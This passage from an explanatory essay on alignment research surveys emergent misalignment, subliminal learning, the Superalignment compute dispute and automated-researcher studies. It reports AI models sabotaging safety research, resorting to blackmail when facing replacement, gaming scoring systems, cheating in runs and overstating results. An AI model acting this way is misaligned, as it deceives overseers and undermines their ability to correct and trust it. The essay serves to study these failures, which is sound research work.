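which is 5% for one attempt and 40% for ten, and passes one half only at the fourteenth. Purer data also helped. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that when even a tenth of the training data was ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o's misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%. At that rate, it takes about 173 attempts to have an even chance of seeing one.

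Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper.

### The follow-up in 2025

So many people asked to work on the effect that the team published a list of ideas, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, on 1 March. Its two authors didn't plan to track who was working on what, because most of the problems were so open-ended that separate groups probably wouldn't duplicate each other's work.

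By 22 March, an outside group had trained its own copy and disputed the interpretation. It reported in *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* that its model chatted about religion as a believer and played a convincing drunk. The group suspected that fine-tuning had broken the training that makes a chatbot polite and consistent, leaving something closer to a raw text predictor. One of the original researchers replied that the group had compared its model only with the untouched GPT-4o. Training on secure code also makes GPT-4o less coherent, so the useful test was whether the insecure-code model was more human-like than the secure-code model. Evans's talk in April raised another problem for the group's theory, because raw text predictors also became misaligned when his team trained them on insecure code.

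In June, researchers at Imperial College London produced the effect more cleanly by training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Quanta Magazine reports that these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent. The researchers also found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same internal direction for misalignment.

OpenAI published its own study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the same month. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, produced misalignment. So did reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers without showing the model any examples of them.

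To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that most reliably made it misaligned. The feature with the strongest effect represented a toxic persona. Weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour, a success for sparse autoencoders as a tool for discovery. The researchers also repaired a model that had been trained on insecure code by training it further on only 200 harmless examples.

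Later in 2025, Anthropic tested a more realistic case. Evans explains in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training similar to Anthropic's usual training, and then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute followed this up outside Anthropic's private systems in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and released their code.

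### How many papers, by whom and at what cost

There seems to be no published count of the follow-ups, but there were at least 40 in 21 months, including a few informal write-ups. This count merges the studies of emergent misalignment cited in three 2026 papers (Schreiber and Goldstein; Li, Dai and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*; and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*) and adds the other 2026 papers discussed below. The true number must be higher, since each paper cites only the work relevant to it.

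Companies and a government institute wrote some of the most prominent follow-ups of 2025, but most of the 2026 papers discussed here come from universities, including Bonn, Chicago, Jerusalem, Maryland and Zurich. The wider growth in safety papers also came mainly from outside the safety organisations. Papers rarely show whether an author is a student, so counting authors by career stage would require other records.

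Many of the experiments were small. Most researchers used LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to adjust it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B, and α sets the size of the adjustment. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, rank 1 means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, which can still be enough to produce emergent misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* used a model with 4 billion parameters and 500 training steps per dataset, which should be possible on a single graphics card. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models of up to 671 billion parameters and scored more than a million responses. None of these studies seems to state its cost in dollars.

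### Did the follow-ups explain anything?

The main disagreement is about personas. In Evans's account, a model has learned from its original training text what many kinds of character are like. An assistant who sneaks flaws into code but is otherwise kind would be a very odd character, so training a model to sneak in flaws makes it generally malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* supports part of this account with the finding that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general version is more stable and efficient. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found persona features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages with stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). When they strengthened single features in a healthy model, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned.

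Li and colleagues reject the persona account. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data inside the model *before* the bad training. If a is the model's activation for a question and c is the average for the training prompts, the distance is

1 − cos(a, c).

The closer a question was, the worse the answers became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They report the best layer of each network, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. When they told a model to play an evil character instead, how bad its answers were didn't depend on distance at all. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues had also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that activations before the training predict which answers will turn bad.

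These results rule out a complete switch to an evil persona, but not a persona that appears mainly in situations resembling the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found such a persona when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip.

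The same experiments also showed that repairs can be incomplete. GPT-4o trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary chat passed the standard test, yet 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt asked it to format them as Python code. Even training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code left some misalignment in such contexts. OpenAI's 200 examples had therefore shown that a model could pass the test again, but not that its misalignment was gone. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that forty examples of good financial advice seemed to fix their model and even protect it from further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

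Researchers also disagree about why insecure code affects some models and not others. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Evans suspects that weaker models don't understand why undisclosed flaws are malicious. Li and colleagues suggest instead that code looks too unlike the test questions. They rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, the code versions produced misalignment about half as often as the advice versions, so format explains part of the pattern, but not why large models are affected anyway. They also found that the shared internal direction from June 2025 is not universal. The direction for medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 with the one for financial advice, but −0.04 with the one for insecure code.

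Schreiber and Goldstein's remedy is to stop training early. In five of the seven cases where a model became misaligned, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the task without a statistically significant loss of alignment. These early versions may still have lost some alignment undetected, and one of them behaved like the fully trained model under adversarial prompts.

The follow-ups improved understanding, but unevenly. According to Domingues and colleagues, each demonstration added a new way to cause the effect but usually reused the original test, so measurement hardly changed. Every explanation rests on its own mix of models, data and training, so the explanations can't be compared. Domingues and colleagues built a common test that scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and found that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. This test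 took 21 months and at least 40 papers to appear, although the need for it was visible much earlier.

### Subliminal learning

A second surprise followed in July 2025. A team that included Evans and Alex Cloud, an Anthropic fellow, made a "teacher" model favour owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and it often named the owl as its favourite animal. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that misalignment could spread this way too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with known bad associations. The effect largely required teacher and student to come from the same base model, which suggests that the numbers don't carry a hidden message that models in general could read.

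One outside researcher replicated parts of the study in three hours on the day it came out, and helped MATS fellows try the same that week. Zur, Loftus and colleagues from several universities soon proposed a mechanism in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. They suggested that the model's outputs are entangled, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "owl" more likely.

The limits of this transfer took longer to find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) showed that the transfer was strongest at middle ranks of LoRA and vanished when all of a model's weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the prompt used in its training and in 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model. The tests used small open-weight models,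 and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the tests don't settle what happened in the original experiments on GPT models.

### Were researchers waiting for a good problem?

The speed of both responses suggests that able people lacked problems they wanted to work on. Dozens of groups had the skills, equipment and time to start almost at once. If the field had already had plenty of problems this good and been short only of people, a new one should have attracted only a few researchers.

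But the people who responded may have left other useful work to do so. OpenAI's researchers presumably had other projects, and what they gave up counts against the gain, as it did when biologists moved into subfields whose star scientists had died. Emergent misalignment was also unusually convenient to study, with public data, runs that needed little compute and a test that a language model could score. Sparse autoencoders had attracted people for similar reasons, but convenience is little evidence of a problem's importance.

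A supporter of the headcount claim can reply that the effect went unnoticed because too few people were looking. If 50 researchers work with fine-tuned models and each has a 1% chance per year of stumbling on such an effect, the average wait is two years, and doubling the number of researchers halves it. Betley's story fits this explanation, and he worries that others narrowly miss such findings. However, routinely asking every new model a few dozen unrelated questions might raise each researcher's chance from 1% to 5%, which would help as much as having five times as many researchers.

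Two facts suggest that how researchers looked mattered more than how many were looking. Betley's insecure code came from *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier paper on hidden backdoors, so other researchers had already trained models to write such code. And Evans's group was involved in at least three of these surprises. The third, also an accident, was a model that acted as if it lived in the 19th century after learning outdated names for birds. If 50 groups had equal chances each time, the probability of one group being involved in all three would be (1/50)², or 1 in 2,500. The discoveries were not independent, since the group learned from the first one where to look, but that kind of learning is a large part of research taste.

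Better evidence could come from asking the people who wrote the 40 follow-ups what they were doing in the six months before they started. If many were between projects or new to alignment, the field had idle labour; if they dropped other work, labour only moved between topics. For the discovery itself, it would help to know how many groups had trained a capable model on narrowly bad data before February 2025 without asking it about anything else. Many such near misses would point to researchers' habits and taste, and very few would favour the headcount claim. An experiment could give fine-tuned models with undisclosed side effects to teams of different sizes and levels of experience, and measure whether size or experience does more to help teams notice them.

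## OpenAI's compute pledge and the cost of experiments

Most of the follow-ups to emergent misalignment needed little computing power. Research on the largest models needs far more, so compute may be the scarce input there even if it isn't elsewhere. OpenAI had a great deal of compute and publicly promised its Superalignment team a large share of it, yet the team's members said they couldn't get enough.

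### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work, so that compute would eventually substitute for researchers. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over the four years.

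The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to 20%. The team received compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Five of the six said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The sixth said the problem had existed from the start.

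An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length, reported that the promised 20% was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got 1% to 2% of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believe OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

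### Did OpenAI break the promise?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units in each, or 2 units a year for three years and 14 in the last.

The New Yorker's 1% to 2% is a share of the company's compute, which was presumably growing. If capacity had doubled to 200 units, the team would have had 2 to 4 units, still short of 5. Even at 2%, the team would have had 5 units only if capacity had reached 250. So the team's experience probably fits only the last reading, in which most of the compute arrives at the end. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much of the pledged compute it has used so far.

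OpenAI says the promise was never for one team. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five US senators asked the company what share of its compute went to safety research if it wasn't 20%. NDTV (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reaffirmed the promise, and that Altman described it as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

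OpenAI said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports Altman. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described this as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models. Altman's wording seems to cover both. He also left out "secured to date", so a reader could take his statement for a much larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

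OpenAI also defended closing the team, saying it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes considered both sides of this change in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted more testing of models under development. They may have refused the team's requests because they thought other work would do more for safety, or because they put products first, as Leike believed. Outsiders can't tell which without records of the requests.

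### What the team was short of

A team can be short of compute even when its company has plenty. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win the team a larger allocation, and he never returned to work after November 2023. More recruits would have had to share the same compute, so the claim that researchers are in short supply looks wrong for this team.

It is much less clear how much research the shortage prevented. In December 2023 the team published a study of weaker models supervising stronger ones, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody has published a list of those ideas. Most of the testimony comes from anonymous sources who had reason to be angry, although the two investigations agree on the main point.

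The team may still have had plenty of compute by outside standards. If 20% was worth $1 billion over four years, then 1% was worth $12.5 million a year, or about $42,000 a month for each of 25 people, and 2% was worth about $83,000 a month each. An Anthropic fellow gets about $15,000 a month in compute. The comparison is crude, particularly if the team had the worst chips, but it suggests that the same budget can be generous for one research question and far too small for another.

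### A ladder of costs

Circuit studies on GPT-2 Small are at the cheap end, since a free online notebook is usually enough. For anything that involves training, a common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to produce an output and four more to work out how to change it. Suppose that somebody fine-tunes a model with 30 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens:

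6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) = 5.4 × 10¹⁷

A chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish the run in 45 minutes, which costs about $2.25 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. LoRA needs somewhat less compute. With repeated runs and thousands of scored answers, a whole study might cost a few hundred dollars.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cost more. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained a set for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. An SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches and roughly a day, or 195 chip-hours. That costs less than $600 at the same assumed rent. But the activations used to train it fill about 100 tebibytes of disk for just one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. A researcher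 who knew the right settings could generate the activations during training instead of storing them, though a newcomer rarely knows the settings in advance.

An SAE shows one place in a network, so tracing a computation from start to finish requires many. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Training them took more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so on the chip assumed above, a fifth of that would take about 87,000 hours and cost $260,000, excluding storage and engineers' salaries. The engineering was also hard, because training one SAE at full speed on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than a gibibyte of data from disk every second.

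The next set, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), was larger, with about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. It includes tools that follow features from one layer to another. These take a lot of computation because they can learn a separate set of weights for every pair of layers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* used one on an 18-layer model. If each layer feeds itself and all later ones, there are 18 × 19/2 = 171 sets of output weights, compared with 18 for a separate tool for each layer. A 36-layer model would have 666. Google DeepMind found ways to cut the computation, but still trained the version that spans all layers only for its two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

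The table gives rough costs and a judgement of who could do each kind of work with their usual resources.

| Work | Cost of compute | Student | Fellow | University group | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace a circuit in GPT-2 Small | $0 to $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune an open-weight model | A few dollars a run, hundreds for a study | With a small grant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
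| Train one wide SAE | Under $600, plus storage | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a set like Gemma Scope | About $260,000, plus 20 pebibytes of storage | No | No | With a large grant | Yes |
| Study a frontier model's insides or change its training | Up to $1 billion or more, and not for sale | No | Only through the owner's staff | No | On its own models |

A lab that pays to train a set of SAEs can share them, so other researchers don't have to pay again. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that high costs were limiting SAE research outside industry, and they released theirs free of charge. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes an online demo and a tutorial that runs in a browser. A student can therefore use tools that only a company could have made. But the company chooses the models and the method, and outsiders who distrust either have to find the money for an alternative.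 The free tools also helped researchers show that SAEs did worse than simple probes.

### Compute outside the companies

In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. About two thirds rated their satisfaction with their compute at 3 or less out of 5. The study also found that four graphics cards could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 cards for three days. The four-card run would take 1,728 card-hours, or about $5,200 at $3 an hour. The survey is weak evidence about alignment because it was small and covered AI research in general, and conditions have since improved.

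Fellowships account for some of the improvement. The $8,000 a month that MATS offers for compute would more than pay for Pythia-1B. Anthropic's $15,000 would rent nearly seven chips around the clock. Grants for smaller projects, like BlueDot's, are typically a few hundred dollars, which would cover most of the fine-tuning experiments in the table. A student without a programme or grant may still have nothing to spend.

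Researchers with enough money still have to fit large models into memory. The largest open-weight model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study of emergent misalignment has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need nine GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research project based at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models running so that many people can share them. Researchers write an experiment on their own computers and send it to NDIF, which runs it on the model and returns the activations they asked for. This helps more with reading and changing activations than with training.

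Better open-weight models have also widened the range of questions that a researcher with one graphics card can study. In 2022, a student could look closely at GPT-2 Small, which could hardly hold a conversation. Gemma 3 models can reason through a problem in several steps or refuse a request, and Google DeepMind has released tools that let outsiders study how the chat versions do this.

### Access is a separate problem

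Extra compute doesn't help researchers who can't access the model. Companies that sell access to their best models usually let customers send and receive text but not see the activations in between. Anthropic's own fellows also work mostly from outside, using open-source models and public interfaces, according to an Anthropic job advertisement. They have compute but little of the access that the Superalignment team had, though that team lacked enough compute.

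Some important experiments need hardly any compute. Anthropic's researchers found the direction for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using one pair of contrasting prompts. A student could do the same on an open-weight model in minutes. But nobody outside Anthropic could have done it on Claude, at any price, unless Anthropic gave them access to the model's internals.

MATS Research's interviewees in late 2025 described a further barrier. At the leading companies, some staff explore new safety methods and others build them into products. A method that makes a model less harmful mustn't also make it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS Research concludes that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". That may be slightly too strong, since an outsider can measure the same trade-offs on an open-weight model with public tests. But outsiders don't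 have the company's code or its real users, and they don't have to meet the many other demands on the company's model.

Companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, so training more fellows of the usual kind would do little for this part of the field. Some interviewees' organisations suggested giving fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase to practise on, where they would submit changes for review as employees do. This would teach them the engineering but wouldn't show them how a safety method behaves in a real product.

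### The case for small experiments

Several well-known results seem to be evidence against a shortage of compute or access. Researchers demonstrated emergent misalignment with only 6,000 training examples and a public fine-tuning service. Anthropic lists subliminal learning and an open-source version of circuit tracing among its fellows' projects. In another project, which required the models' outputs but not their weights, fellows put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated offices where they could send emails on their own. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals.

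These successes are biased evidence, because people mostly run the experiments they can afford. Suppose researchers run 500 cheap experiments, each with a 2% chance of becoming influential, and 10 expensive ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, the cheap experiments would produce 10 influential results and the expensive ones 2, even though each expensive experiment was ten times as likely to succeed.

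The cheap experiments could still be better value. At $1,000 each, the 500 cost $50,000 per influential result, while the expensive ones, at $250,000 each, cost $1.25 million per result. A funder with a fixed budget would choose the small experiments unless the large ones answered questions that small ones can't. Some large experiments do, since insecure code consistently misaligned only two very large models in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests. A researcher who had tried it only on small models might have found nothing and moved on.

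Cheap experiments also depend on what companies have already paid for. Betley could afford to fine-tune GPT-4o because OpenAI had already trained the model and let customers fine-tune it. Even then, OpenAI's automatic checks on training data nearly prevented the discovery.

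## Automated alignment researchers: what cheap labour changed

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues wrote that a shortage of alignment researchers matters because the time they spend on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer and riskier ideas, which need human judgement more. They therefore gave a well-specified problem to automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves. OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped to build such a researcher, and its former co-leader, Jan Leike, worked on this study.

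Experiments with automated alignment researchers (AARs) come closest to testing the claim that young subfields are short of researchers, because they added labour while keeping the problem the same. If labour was the scarce input, useful results should rise sharply. The test is imperfect because the agents also used extra compute, and experienced people had already put a lot of work into preparing the problem.

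### Learning from a weaker teacher

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which the Superalignment team had also studied. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and they will make mistakes when judging those systems' answers. To imitate this, researchers use a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. In the main experiment, the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The teacher labelled which of two chat responses was better, and the student learned from those labels. A good training method gets the student to use its existing knowledge and outperform the teacher, rather than copy the teacher's mistakes.

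Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak teacher score) ÷ (fully supervised score − weak teacher score)

The fully supervised score is what the student achieves after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better response 60% of the time and a fully supervised student does so 80% of the time. A student that reaches 70% has a PGR of (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

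These chat responses have correct labels, which the researchers hid from the agents, so a computer could calculate the PGR of every attempt. This makes the task an outcome-gradable problem, meaning one where progress can be scored automatically. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

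### Nine agents and two people

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. With the invented scores above, their student would be right 64.6% of the time. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97, or 79.4% in the example. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in compute and model usage.

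The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, made the test data more like practice data. Some agents raised their scores on other tasks without solving the problem. On maths questions, for instance, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries.

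A fairer test is whether the methods work on other tasks. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but left the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the student's first guesses, and the student was much worse at judging code than maths.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines that with the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers response A, and is right 70% of the time on such examples whichever response is better, but the student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

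0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student had no opinion and gave A a 50% chance, the answer would be 0.7 and the teacher's label would stand. On Anthropic's production data, the student's opinions were too weak to correct many labels. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues had tried only one simple way of asking the model for its opinion, and they suspect that a better one might help.

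The method that scored a PGR of 0.97 may never have been tested in production. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method failed in production, and Anthropic's summary also describes the method tested there as the most effective one, but the full study gives that method a PGR of 0.78.

So far, cheap labour had produced a very large gain on the problem as the researchers had posed it, but no measurable gain on a model that people use. With a PGR of 0.97, only 0.03 remained to gain, so adding a tenth agent or a sixth day would have achieved little until somebody devised a harder version of the problem. Fast gains on a well-defined problem followed by a stall are what we would expect if good problems were in short supply.

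### Ten failures and 28 researchers

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used more varied problems and a better human comparison. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

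Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each one, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls further than the ordinary average when a method does poorly on one benchmark. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

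Experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% | 2.8 |
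| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | – |
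| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

These methods transferred better than the ones from April. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one, the result didn't generalise.

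The models' other abilities suffered somewhat. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the first version of the paper, says that the methods preserved general capability, while the later version says they "largely" did. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Given the sample sizes, the check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

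The human comparison used 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 per agent-hour, this cost 6.4 × 5 × $4 = $128, excluding GPUs. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so a single idea cost up to $1,200. (For reward hacking, social bias and power seeking, no human idea that passed the capability check had scored above zero. On the other four failures, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.)

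But each person had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while a typical team of agents tried about 150 methods and learned from every score. Picking the highest-scoring of 150 methods also overstates how good that method is. If all 150 were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and don't treat the comparison as direct.

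Averages make the agents' advantage over humans look larger than it is. In Anthropic's account of the deception results, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. But this compares the winners of long searches with untested first attempts. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

A fair comparison would let the researchers test their ideas too. The GPU time for 150 half-hour training runs would cost about $225 at $3 an hour, but half an hour of a researcher's time for each run would cost $11,250. People might well match the agents' results under those conditions, but at a much higher cost. The study therefore shows that agents can test far more ideas than people for the same money, but not whether their ideas are better.

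### Can many attempts replace taste?

The two studies seem to disagree about how much guidance agents need. In April, each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. These suggestions helped a great deal. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. These agents still reached almost three times the human PGR, but fell well short of 0.97.

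Wen and colleagues tracked this crowding by sorting the agents' ideas into 11 families and calculating the Shannon entropy, a measure of variety:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working on each family. Nine agents on nine different families would give 3.17 bits, while six on self-training and three on one other family would give 0.92 bits.

In August, Chen and colleagues found that human guidance made no measurable difference. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both sets reached similar scores. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either, and teams that explored more widely did no better.

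One difference is that the April suggestions were vague and the human ideas in August were specific. In early trials, the April team also asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse. Many of these ideas sounded sensible but failed, and agents committed to them wasted time they could have spent following up early results. Both studies are therefore evidence against fixing the details beforehand. The August agents could abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try, so agents in the two sets of runs may have ended up doing much the same thing.

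The problems also differed in how well published methods already worked. For weak-to-strong supervision, the best published method that the researchers tuned had reached only 0.23, so agents that all followed the literature would get stuck near that score. Sycophancy already had a good published remedy, so it did little harm that 98% of the agents' methods for it were versions of that remedy.

Anthropic argues that a large number of cheap attempts might make up for a lack of research taste. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, compared with one in 50 of an agent's, so that the expert needs five attempts on average and the agent needs 50. The agent is the better choice if an attempt takes an hour and costs a few dollars, but the expert's judgement is worth a great deal if an attempt costs $250,000 or if nobody can tell for months whether it worked. Chen and colleagues expect this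 to become a problem for alignment, because some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days.

Human taste also entered the experiments through published research, which four other agents had surveyed before the August agents began. When Chen and colleagues removed this survey in a trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they ran each version only once. The agents therefore seem to have benefited from choices that earlier researchers had made. They supplied plenty of tactical taste by designing experiments and interpreting the results, but people had made the strategic decision about which problem was worth working on.

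Cheap AI labour was not enough in a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing one. Their results were compared with a method from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, then overstated their findings. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match the human method, which suggests that carrying out an idea was also difficult.

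This task also had a score, so having a score doesn't by itself make a problem easy for agents. Anthropic's agents had weak starting points and a lot of room to improve, whereas Epoch AI's had to beat a method that people had already refined. Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast, so the 15% figure may soon be out of date.

### Someone has to choose the measure

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment. Agents need a metric they can improve only by making real progress.

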